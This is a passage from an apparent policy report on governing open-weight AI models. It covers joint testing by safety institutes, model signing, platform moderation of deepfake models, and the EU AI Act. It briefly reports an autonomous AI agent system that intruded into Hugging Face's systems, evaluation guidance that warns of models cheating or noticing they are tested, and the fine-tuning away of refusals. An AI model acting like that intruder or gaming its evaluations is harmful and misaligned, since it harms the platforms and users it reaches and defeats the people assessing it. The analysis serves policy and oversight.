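The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one standard set-up, Model E succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode and a tenth on Cybench. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average Intercode score by about 39% but hardly changed Model F's success rate. (Seah and colleagues' list of key findings swaps the two models, contradicting their own analysis.) Doubling the amount of text that Model E could process and write on each task made almost no difference.

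Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. One Intercode task directed the agent to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A more capable agent might have worked around them, but the scores may still understate what the models could do.

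Averages can also understate the danger from someone who keeps trying, and nobody can limit the number of attempts when a model's weights are open. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97).

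Although the United States was absent, the testers used a version of Cybench that the US centre had written and published. Shared software can evidently keep some cooperation going when an institute drops out.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each institute's role in the three exercises. The leaders always ran the models and supplied the main methods. For the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud and graded the responses in Kiswahili, but Singapore ran the tasks and wrote the grading guides. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so a lack of money alone does not explain the pattern. Either country may have chosen its role.

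Adan and colleagues argue that each participant should get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. Open weights partly solve the access problem, because Kenya can download Mistral Large without anyone's permission. Kenya would still need computers, staff and a say in how the Network scores the results. India, which is not a member, had no institute of its own to check the Hindi and Telugu tests.

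The same concern applies to distributed projects, whose contributors may live in countries with no institute in the Network. Any Telugu speakers among the 30B model's volunteers could check results that an automatic judge is likely to get wrong, but the Network has not published a way for them to do so.

### A new name and a narrower purpose

Members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a "re-focus" to help the science of measurement keep pace with the technology.

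*Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the network's name change. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names that year. The network's stated purpose had changed too. The founding members wanted to find solutions to AI's risks and minimise harm, while the December announcement gives more space to public trust and the adoption of AI.

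This could be called a refocus, because the joint exercises had concentrated on methods from the beginning and the Network never had any power over unsafe models to give up. But there are also signs of retreat. Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by October 2026, and the Network's main publication since the renaming leaves out tests of safeguards, which were the subject of the multilingual exercise. The Network's purpose has probably narrowed, though it was already modest.

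### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- publish enough detail for others to repeat it
- match the model's settings to the purpose, whether that is its best performance or ordinary use
- check the quality of the test and its results
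- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give the uncertainty in the results and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

The members left open whether evaluations should use risk models, what to prioritise when resources are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.

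A risk model describes how the ability under test could lead to real harm. Without one, a score on a biology test has no clear connection to misuse. A year earlier, the US centre's draft guidelines had included a similar exercise, the threat profile, in their first objective. The ten institutes had not agreed on whether evaluators should build a risk model, partly because some tests only compare general abilities.

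The Network published its first practice document in July 2026, when it met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It builds on NIST's AI 800-2 and takes them through the work in order:

1. State why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
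2. Choose suitable benchmarks. They should be neither too easy nor too hard, and the model should not have seen the answers in training.
3. Plan the prompts, settings and scoring, then experiment to draw out the relevant level of performance.
4. Write and document the code, labelling each version.
5. Start with small runs, and keep full records of what the model and any automatic judge wrote.
6. Look for faults, including models that cheat or notice that they are in a test.

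The third step includes a rule against tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score. Evaluators should set aside a handful of questions for exploration, about 70 to 80% for tuning and about 20 to 30% for the final test. With 400 questions, they might use 4, 300 and 96. A model that got half of the last 96 right would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, too wide to distinguish two similar models. The document describes its percentages as only a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in a set matters more.

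Neither of these publications covers modified open models or distributed projects. The July document comes closest when it warns that evaluators who run a model on their own machines may accidentally weaken it, for example through quantisation. It recommends that they compare early results with the developer's published scores, and record whether safeguards were on or off and how they tried to get round them. These precautions are useful for testing one copy of the 30B model, but they do not help anyone judge whether the results still apply after a stranger fine-tunes it, or decide who should repeat the tests.

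The document does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, assessments that need experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, uplift studies, the design of new tests, or the interpretation of results. These topics include most of the difficult work on misuse. The Network may return to some of them and plans to look at agents next.

The 30B model's volunteers could follow nearly all of the July guidance, since running a public benchmark requires neither legal status nor control over users. They could divide the work among themselves and publish the records for others to check. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three papers by individual members that the volunteers might also use. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to work out which results would change a decision, then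 start with light tests. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold dangerous details, such as jailbreaking methods and data on weapons. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole system in realistic conditions.

### Shared measurements without shared decisions

The institutes have coordinated a good deal of measurement work, including software, records, translation and checks on automatic judges. Formal standards bodies can build on that work. The institutes have not published a common threshold for dangerous abilities, a procedure for advising against a release, or a joint plan for responding to misuse of a model that is already public. Britain and the United States have since assessed Kimi K3 together, but not through the ten-member network.

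Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes test the 30B model before release and get the same score on questions about laboratory work, but only the Canadian officials consider the risk acceptable. The volunteers would receive conflicting advice even though the test results agreed. If the institutes discovered the problem only after release, they would also have to decide who should contact the hosting platform and who should warn the police.

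There is a good case for starting with measurement. The pilot produced scores of 73.3 and 82.7 for the same model on the same test, and a common threshold is of little use if institutes cannot agree on which side of it a model falls. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, argues that better measurement should help governments manage risks before they cause harm. Ten governments with different laws can also agree on better measurement, whereas the network might never have met if it had begun by demanding a veto over releases.

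But better measurement does not lead to decisions by itself. The Canadian and Japanese officials in the example disagree about how much risk to accept, and better testing would not change that. Delay is also harmful when managing open weights. The US centre thought a leading open model trailed the frontier by eight months, but the Network took more than twice that long, 20 months from its first meeting, to publish guidance on one kind of test.

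Some forms of cooperation need much less precision than setting a numerical threshold. The institutes could agree now on who contacts a project's maintainers when a test gives an alarming result, and on which hosting platforms to warn. Each could also publish a rough description of what help a model would have to give a novice weapon-maker for the institute to advise against release. A distributed project would then at least know before training where its members' governments disagreed.

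## Hosting platforms, model provenance and reports of misuse, 2024 to 2026

An institute that wanted to warn the 30B model's maintainers about an alarming test result would first have to find out whom to contact. Open-source software projects solved this problem long ago, and Mozilla had urged NIST to build on their practices. Five of these are useful for models: a named security contact, coordinated disclosure of flaws, shared identifiers for flaws, signed releases and lists of components. However, programmers developed them for flaws that somebody can repair.

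### Contacts, disclosure and shared numbers

A security contact is an address where anyone can report a problem privately. The same arrangement works for models with almost no changes. The 30B project could have three maintainers in different time zones read a shared mailbox, which costs almost nothing and needs no legal entity. Keeping the mailbox staffed is harder, because volunteers may leave once they have published the model.

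In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, and they agree on a date to publish it, often about 90 days later. By then the maintainers should have released a fix. This works well for the ordinary code that comes with a model, such as a weight-loading script with a bug that lets an attacker run commands. It works less well when the model itself doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, because the maintainers can't patch the copies people already have.

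A dangerous ability is even harder to handle. Suppose a researcher finds that the 30B model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus. The developers could remove the knowledge from version 2, but version 1 would remain on thousands of machines. Private disclosure is still worthwhile because it gives the platform time to stop new downloads and officials time to warn companies that sell the materials. But after 90 days there may be no repair to announce, and a detailed public account would mainly help attackers identify the model.

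Software flaws also receive public numbers under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme. A hospital can look up a number and learn, for example, that every version of a program before 2.4 has the flaw. Models derived from another model don't follow such a sequence, so once people have fine-tuned, merged or quantised the 30B model, somebody has to test each result to learn whether it has the same weakness. CVE numbers are therefore useful for the software around a model, but much less useful for the knowledge contained in the model.

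### Signing the 30B model

A digital signature lets users check that a file is the one its publisher released. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. For the 30B model, it would work like this:

1. A maintainer's software computes a hash of every file in the release. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one weight produces a different one.
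2. The software lists all the files with their hashes.
3. The maintainer signs the whole list with a private key and publishes the signature as a separate file.
4. A user's software recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

Volunteers may not want to guard a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative, in which users check the signature against the signer's account name and the provider that vouches for the account.

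A distributed project has to decide whose account to use for signing. If one maintainer signs, the signature shows that this person, or someone who broke into the account, released the files, but not that the other 199 contributors agreed. The format also accepts self-signed certificates, so a valid signature may prove only that the same unknown person signed two versions.

Signatures also reduce users' dependence on the platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish, reaching internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Users of a signed model could have checked that model themselves if the project had published its key or account name somewhere other than its Hugging Face page.

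### A component list for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes the 30B model to summarise medical letters and publishes the result. The clinic has to sign its new files itself, because the maintainers' signature doesn't cover them. It can also attach two other records, which ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations* distinguishes from the signature. One describes how the clinic built the model, and the other is a component list of its datasets, parent models and software.

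| What the clinic lists | What a later user can verify | What the user has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Its own model files | Nobody has changed them since the clinic signed them | That the model is accurate and still refuses harmful requests |
| The 30B model, with its hashes | The maintainers signed a release with those hashes | That the clinic really started from that release |
| 5,000 medical letters | Nothing, because the letters are confidential | What the letters contain |
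| The training software and its version | Whether that version has publicly numbered flaws | That the clinic really used it |

The user can verify more if the clinic publishes an adapter instead of a complete new model. An adapter leaves the parent model's weights unchanged, so the user can check them against the maintainers' signature.

Developers are still working out how to put such records into the signed file. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add details such as data sources and hardware with another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI. The coalition then approved its own guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). The platforms NVIDIA NGC and Google's Kaggle have already adopted the signatures, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

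Signing protects honest users, for example from a copy without refusals posted under the project's name. It doesn't stop a fraudster, who can train away the 30B model's refusals and validly sign the result with their own key. Signing could also make safety tests more useful. If an institute published the hashes of the files it tested, anyone could check whether they had the same model.

### What Hugging Face requires and checks

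Hugging Face's rules, which the policy archive ConductAtlas captured in August 2026, apply to everyone who uploads a model. Before uploading anything, users must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The company can remove content and suspend or close accounts. Under this rule, whoever owns the account that uploads the 30B model is responsible.

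In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that Australians had used models from platforms like Hugging Face to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms for all account holders. If the company fails to act on breaches, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety thus changed the rules for the 30B model's uploaders in all 25 countries, and the Network has no comparable power.

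Hugging Face also lets a model's publishers restrict access through gating, which is off by default. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must then share their username and email address with the publishers, who can ask for more information. Everyone who asks gets access automatically unless the publishers change the setting. Automatic approval gives the 30B project a list of email addresses but keeps hardly anyone out. Reviewing 50,000 requests by hand, at two minutes each, would take the volunteers nearly 1,700 hours, and any approved user could still pass on a copy.

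According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file for malware and warns users about unsafe ones. This protects people from files that would attack their computers, but a model that writes convincing fraud messages would pass the scan because it contains no malware.

### Counting deepfake models

The clearest evidence on how well platforms enforce their rules concerns deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people labelled as celebrities were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

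The researchers then examined variants of two popular families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They read each variant's name and description and labelled it by hand.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Variants meant to depict a real person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |

About 96% of these deepfake models targeted women, and the researchers saw no sign that any of the subjects had consented.

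Most deepfake models are LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which take little data and computing power to make. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights in an image model has about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA adapter leaves this grid unchanged and trains two thin grids, such as 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together, the thin grids have about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. Hawkins and colleagues found guides claiming that 20 pictures of a person, 15 minutes and a consumer computer were enough to make one.

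These counts are probably too low, since they leave out models that people keep to themselves or share privately. However, the same model may appear on both platforms, and the celebrity count relies on uploaders' own tags. The researchers generated no images for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many models produce sexual ones. Only 77 of the celebrity models were tagged "nude", but nearly 5,000 were tagged "sexy", and uploaders had reason to avoid explicit tags.

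Both platforms had rules against this kind of abuse. Hugging Face forbade content published without the consent of the people it represents, but still hosted nearly 200 of the models. Civitai's rules mainly covered the pictures on a model's page, so an uploader could advertise a model with innocent pictures and let users generate the abusive ones. Civitai did better on child abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for it, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model there designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. This suggests that a platform can keep some material off its public pages by checking uploads in advance.

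Banning prolific uploaders might also help. The 34,439 models came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975.

### What the platforms did next

In May 2025 Civitai went much further and banned all models and images of real people. The ban, announced in *Policy Update* (2025), covered even material suitable for children. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue talks with payment companies. 404 Media reported that Civitai had already stopped people earning money from such content.

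Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models, and other users organised to save them. By July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that anyone could search the archive with a public tool. Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of offending models, including one intended for making sexual content with a teenage likeness of an actress. The company removed some but not all of them and did not ban the main uploaders.

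Even so, 5,000 is only about 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and other copies may have gone elsewhere, but the ban probably made many of these models harder to find. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to make such pornography significantly harder to produce, at least for a while.

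A year later, the European nonprofit AI Forensics investigated Spaces, the browser-based tools hosted on Hugging Face. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing Spaces undressed a woman in response to a plain request with no trick wording (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). AI Forensics also monitored users' requests, and *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, or about 61% of all requests. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any evidence of moderation. In the full report, also titled *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) caution that they relied partly on a language model to judge the material, and that Hugging Face may have changed its moderation since.

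These findings damage Hugging Face more than the presence of downloadable files does. A Space runs as an online service, so its operator can filter requests, monitor use and switch it off. The usual excuse for open weights, that nobody can control a model on somebody else's computer, does not apply to Spaces.

### Where a report of misuse goes

Anyone who finds a harmful model on Hugging Face can report it on the platform or email its safety team. eSafety's *Hugging Face* directs Australians to the reporting page. A report works best when the reporter can link to a particular model. But a pensioner who has lost money to a fraudster has only the messages, and neither the pensioner nor the bank is likely to know which model generated them.

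Cases that cross borders depend heavily on who takes them up. France's high commissioner for children referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). In the United States, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face about its protections (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). None of these recipients is an AI safety institute.

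The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, makes the case visible internationally. But the monitor draws on news articles, so it is little help with cases journalists have not covered, and an entry does not oblige anyone to act.

The US centre's main channels are for companies. NIST (2026) described agreements in May that help developers and the centre share information, but the 30B project has no company to sign one. NIST has since listed a document from the centre on preparing for and responding to incidents. Judging by its title, it concerns training and evaluation, not misuse by the public.

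The centre's agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data without handing it over, does not fill the gap either, because it does not mention reports of misuse. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes research on testing AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. Similar software might one day let a bank share evidence of fraud with foreign institutes without revealing its customers' details.

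It is therefore unclear whether a report about the 30B model would reach an institute in another country. The volunteers would be safest sending serious reports themselves to the platform, the police and the institutes in their members' countries. Before release, they should agree on these recipients and on who may send details that would help an attacker.

### How much to rely on platforms

Hosting platforms are a good place to control abuse that depends on convenience. Someone who would use a website to make a fake nude of a classmate may not bother to find an archived copy of a model, install software and run the model at home. Platforms can also easily judge a model that is named after an actress and has a folder full of pornography, but the 30B model is much harder to judge because it looks the same whether the next user is a clinic or a fraudster.

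Removing a model from a platform does less to stop determined people, as the Civitai archive showed. They can also find copies on other sites, known as mirrors, or use peer-to-peer systems such as BitTorrent. If a model could help make a biological weapon, a few surviving copies might be enough to cause harm, so removal mainly delays misuse.

One can also reasonably object to giving private companies this much power. Civitai's ban covered harmless pictures as well as abusive ones, and payment companies had more influence over it than any court or parliament. In July 2025 another site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* called payment processors the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. Australia's approach is better in this respect because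 a public regulator enforces published rules, though people in the other 24 countries of the 30B project had no vote on those rules.

A platform that removes models should at least give reasons and hear appeals. Volunteers would need this more than a company would. If Hugging Face took down the 30B model by mistake, the project would have no legal department to contest the decision, and the maintainer whose account was used to upload it would probably have to do so alone.

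## European law on who answers for an open model, 2025 to 2026

Hugging Face can hold the owner of an account responsible for the models uploaded from it. The European Union's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", which can be a company, a public body or a private individual. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, those able to do a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover any such model on the EU market, wherever its makers live, so they could apply to the 30B project.

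### What an open model's provider has to do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The table follows the Commission's *General FAQ*. Roughly, a model has "systemic risk" if its abilities match those of the most advanced models and it could cause large-scale harm.

| Duty | General-purpose model | The same, under a free and open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
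|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

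Only the last row deals with misuse. If their model is below the level of systemic risk, the volunteers could meet every remaining duty and still publish a model that is very useful to fraudsters. They would also have to cooperate with the authorities, because *Article 53* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, exempts them from only the two documentation duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and the economy, and a project that publishes its weights, architecture and instructions has already provided much of the transparency that the paperwork is for. The project may not have revealed what it trained on, so it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The same reasoning explains why the exemption does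 not cover models with systemic risk, since letting people inspect a model's weights does not make it less useful for making weapons.

### Which licences count

A model can qualify for the exemption without being open-source in the sense used so far. Its makers don't have to publish the training code or much about the data, but they must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model for free. A research-only licence would fail this test, and so would one that requires very large users to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done.

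It is less clear whether BLOOM's licence qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission accepts safety terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. BLOOM's ban on harming minors would probably pass. Its bans on giving medical advice and on publishing machine-written text without saying so are more doubtful, because they also cover harmless uses. A project that wants both the exemption and some use restrictions should therefore keep the restrictions few and specific.

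The guidelines also allow a project to verify users for safety reasons before granting access, but it may not unfairly discriminate against them, for example by country of origin. It may use any personal data it collects only for the model's security, and may not gain commercially from it. The 30B project could keep its list of downloaders' email addresses on those terms, but it would risk losing the exemption if it sent advertisements to those addresses.

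Open-source groups have mixed views on how the AI Act treats open source. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the recognition of open source but warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". inno3's *Open source and AI* is more critical. It calls the exclusion of free and open systems "largely formal" because the copyright and summary duties remain. It also says the definition is so minimal that it invites "open washing", in which companies advertise models as open while restricting their use or making them impossible to replicate.

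The Commission's guidelines partly answer the complaint about restrictive licences, but not the one about replication, which matters less for misuse. No duty to assess misuse applies to any model below the systemic-risk level, open or closed. Narrowing the exemption out of concern about misuse would therefore produce more documentation without creating such a duty.

### Where the 30B model falls

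The Commission uses computing power as a first test of which rules apply. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes systemic risk. For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines recommend the same rule of thumb as before, six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, training the 30B model takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations, which is above the lower threshold and about 1/28 of the upper one. To reach 10²⁵, the volunteers would have to train a model of that size on about 56 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

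| Model | Operations | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | Below both thresholds |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Below both thresholds |
| The 30B model | 3.6 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| Covenant-72B | 4.3 × 10²³ (estimate) | General-purpose |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Meta's figure) | Presumed systemic risk |

None of the distributed projects comes near the level at which the Act requires anyone to manage misuse risk.

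The guidelines also allow a second method, which multiplies the number of processors by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they used. This would be awkward for a run on hundreds of strangers' gaming computers, some of which joined for only an afternoon. The rule of thumb needs only two numbers, both of which an open project normally publishes. Estimates from either method must be accurate to within 30%.

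The computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. In distillation, developers train a model to imitate a stronger one, and the European Commission does not require them to count the computing that went into the stronger model. They do have to count the computing used to generate any training text that is not publicly accessible, but that may be far less. A distilled 30B model could therefore be considerably more capable than one would expect from its 3.6 × 10²³ operations.

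In such a case, the Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider's extra duties would begin when the Commission notified it, so for the 30B model the Commission would first have to identify the provider.

### Finding the provider of a joint project

A provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Uploading a model to another party's repository does not make the repository's owner the provider, so Hugging Face would not answer for the 30B model under these rules.

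The European Commission addresses joint projects in one short example. If a "collaborative or consortium" has individuals or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the collaborative itself. The Commission will decide case by case.

This works reasonably well for existing projects. Prime Intellect clearly coordinated INTELLECT-1, though that model is too small for the question to matter much. Hugging Face supplied BigScience's programme managers and often set its deadlines, so it would be the obvious candidate for BLOOM's provider. The question may arise in practice for BLOOM, because providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. BigScience was never a legal entity, and it would be strange to hold a thousand former volunteers jointly responsible for a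 copyright policy.

The 30B project is a harder case because nobody is in overall charge. The three or four maintainers with the upload password look most like coordinators, and the Act allows an individual to be a provider. But they could reply that they published the file only after the group had agreed. The guidelines do not specify whether a coordinator is the person who organises the work, controls the weights or publishes the file, and in a distributed project these may be three different people.

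The maintainers could also argue that their model is not on the market, because that requires somebody to supply it "in the course of a commercial activity", though the supply can be free. The Commission gives a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, which seems to cover the 30B model. But it also set the lower threshold at 10²³ after deciding that certain smaller models, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover. A project with no income and no company behind it could reasonably argue that its model belongs with them. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

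A project could also try to avoid EU duties by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. If a European firm built the model into a product anyway, the firm would become the provider. Excluding the EU would be an odd choice for a project with European contributors, and most of the duties it avoided would be light.

The volunteers would do better to name a coordinator before training, write the copyright policy, and record their data as they collect it. Without good records, a summary of the data would be much harder to write, because they would have to reconstruct it from 200 people's memories.

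### A small change can remove the safeguards

The stranger who fine-tunes the 30B model is a downstream modifier. The European Commission treats a modifier as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Suppose the stranger trains the model on 1 billion more tokens. That takes

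6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations,

or 0.05% of the original 3.6 × 10²³. A third of the original would be 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which means training on about 667 billion tokens. The stranger would have to do 667 times as much work before becoming a provider, and even then would only have to document the changes and the new data.

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, still about 185 times the compute used in the stranger's fine-tune.

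This generous limit makes sense for paperwork, because a clinic that adapts the model to medical letters should not have to do the same paperwork as a company that trains models for a living. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the limit. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, because a modifier can remove trained refusals with much less than a billion tokens of training and stay under the limit, as the clinic does.

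The one-third limit also applies to each modifier separately. If ten people in turn each added a tenth of the original model's training compute, the final model would have had twice as much as the original, but none of them would have exceeded the limit.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it took. The Commission holds those who make large changes to a model responsible because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how those changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee small changes, and removing refusals is among the most foreseeable.

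The makers of the 30B model have no such duty unless the Commission designates the model, so they do not have to plan for someone removing its refusals. A person who removes them does not become a provider.

### The Code of Practice and open release

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, at least until European standards replace it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk.

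Under that chapter, a developer assesses four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. Fraud and sexual imagery are not among them. The developer also looks for other risks, decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, and goes ahead only if the model stays within that limit.

Under the chapter, safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and developers must choose them with their release plans in mind. Trained refusals might meet this requirement while the developer hosts the model, but could hardly do so if it planned to publish the weights. The chapter also suggests staging access as a safeguard, which can include holding back the weights at first. This resembles the gradients of access that Mozilla wanted from NIST.

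The chapter's security rules, which aim to prevent theft, apply until the developer publishes the weights. They do not apply to a model less capable than one people can already download. This exemption rests on marginal risk, since a thief gains very little by stealing such a model. The argument is easier to defend here than as a reason to publish another dangerous model.

By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which had done more than almost any other Western company to popularise open weights, declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were not on the list. Several signatories publish weights,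 but some of the most important sources of open models have not accepted the Code's rules on publishing them.

Developers that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act. They are expected to explain how their own methods comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and the AI Office may send them more questions than it sends signatories.

Smaller developers may also sign the safety chapter, according to the European Commission. The 30B project would first have to find somebody entitled to sign for it. The volunteers could more easily adopt parts of the chapter without signing, such as using its list of risks and deciding in advance what is acceptable. This would bring no legal benefit, but it would give them a better basis for deciding whether to publish.

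### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes the change as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order safeguards or a recall, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

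The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor use after release, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The question about monitoring would be awkward for developers who had published weights, because they can monitor use only on their own service.

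On 11 September a Commission spokesman, responding to incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A recall of the 30B model could remove the maintainers' page, but not the copies that people already have.

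*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. Three civil society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, urged the Commission to go further, using evaluations, removals from the market and fines where necessary. They also wanted the EU to verify providers' declarations about their computing and test results. Such checks would be particularly useful for distributed runs, whose computing totals depend on what a coordinator reports.

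There is no public sign that the Commission has yet fined anyone under these rules or acted against a volunteer project. Those priorities make sense for a small unit, but they mean nobody has tested the Commission's idea of a coordinator in a real dispute.

Under its own rules, the European Commission can request access to a model through a programming interface or its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Open weights make this power easier to use. With the 30B model, for example, the experts could download the weights.

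### What the Digital Omnibus changed

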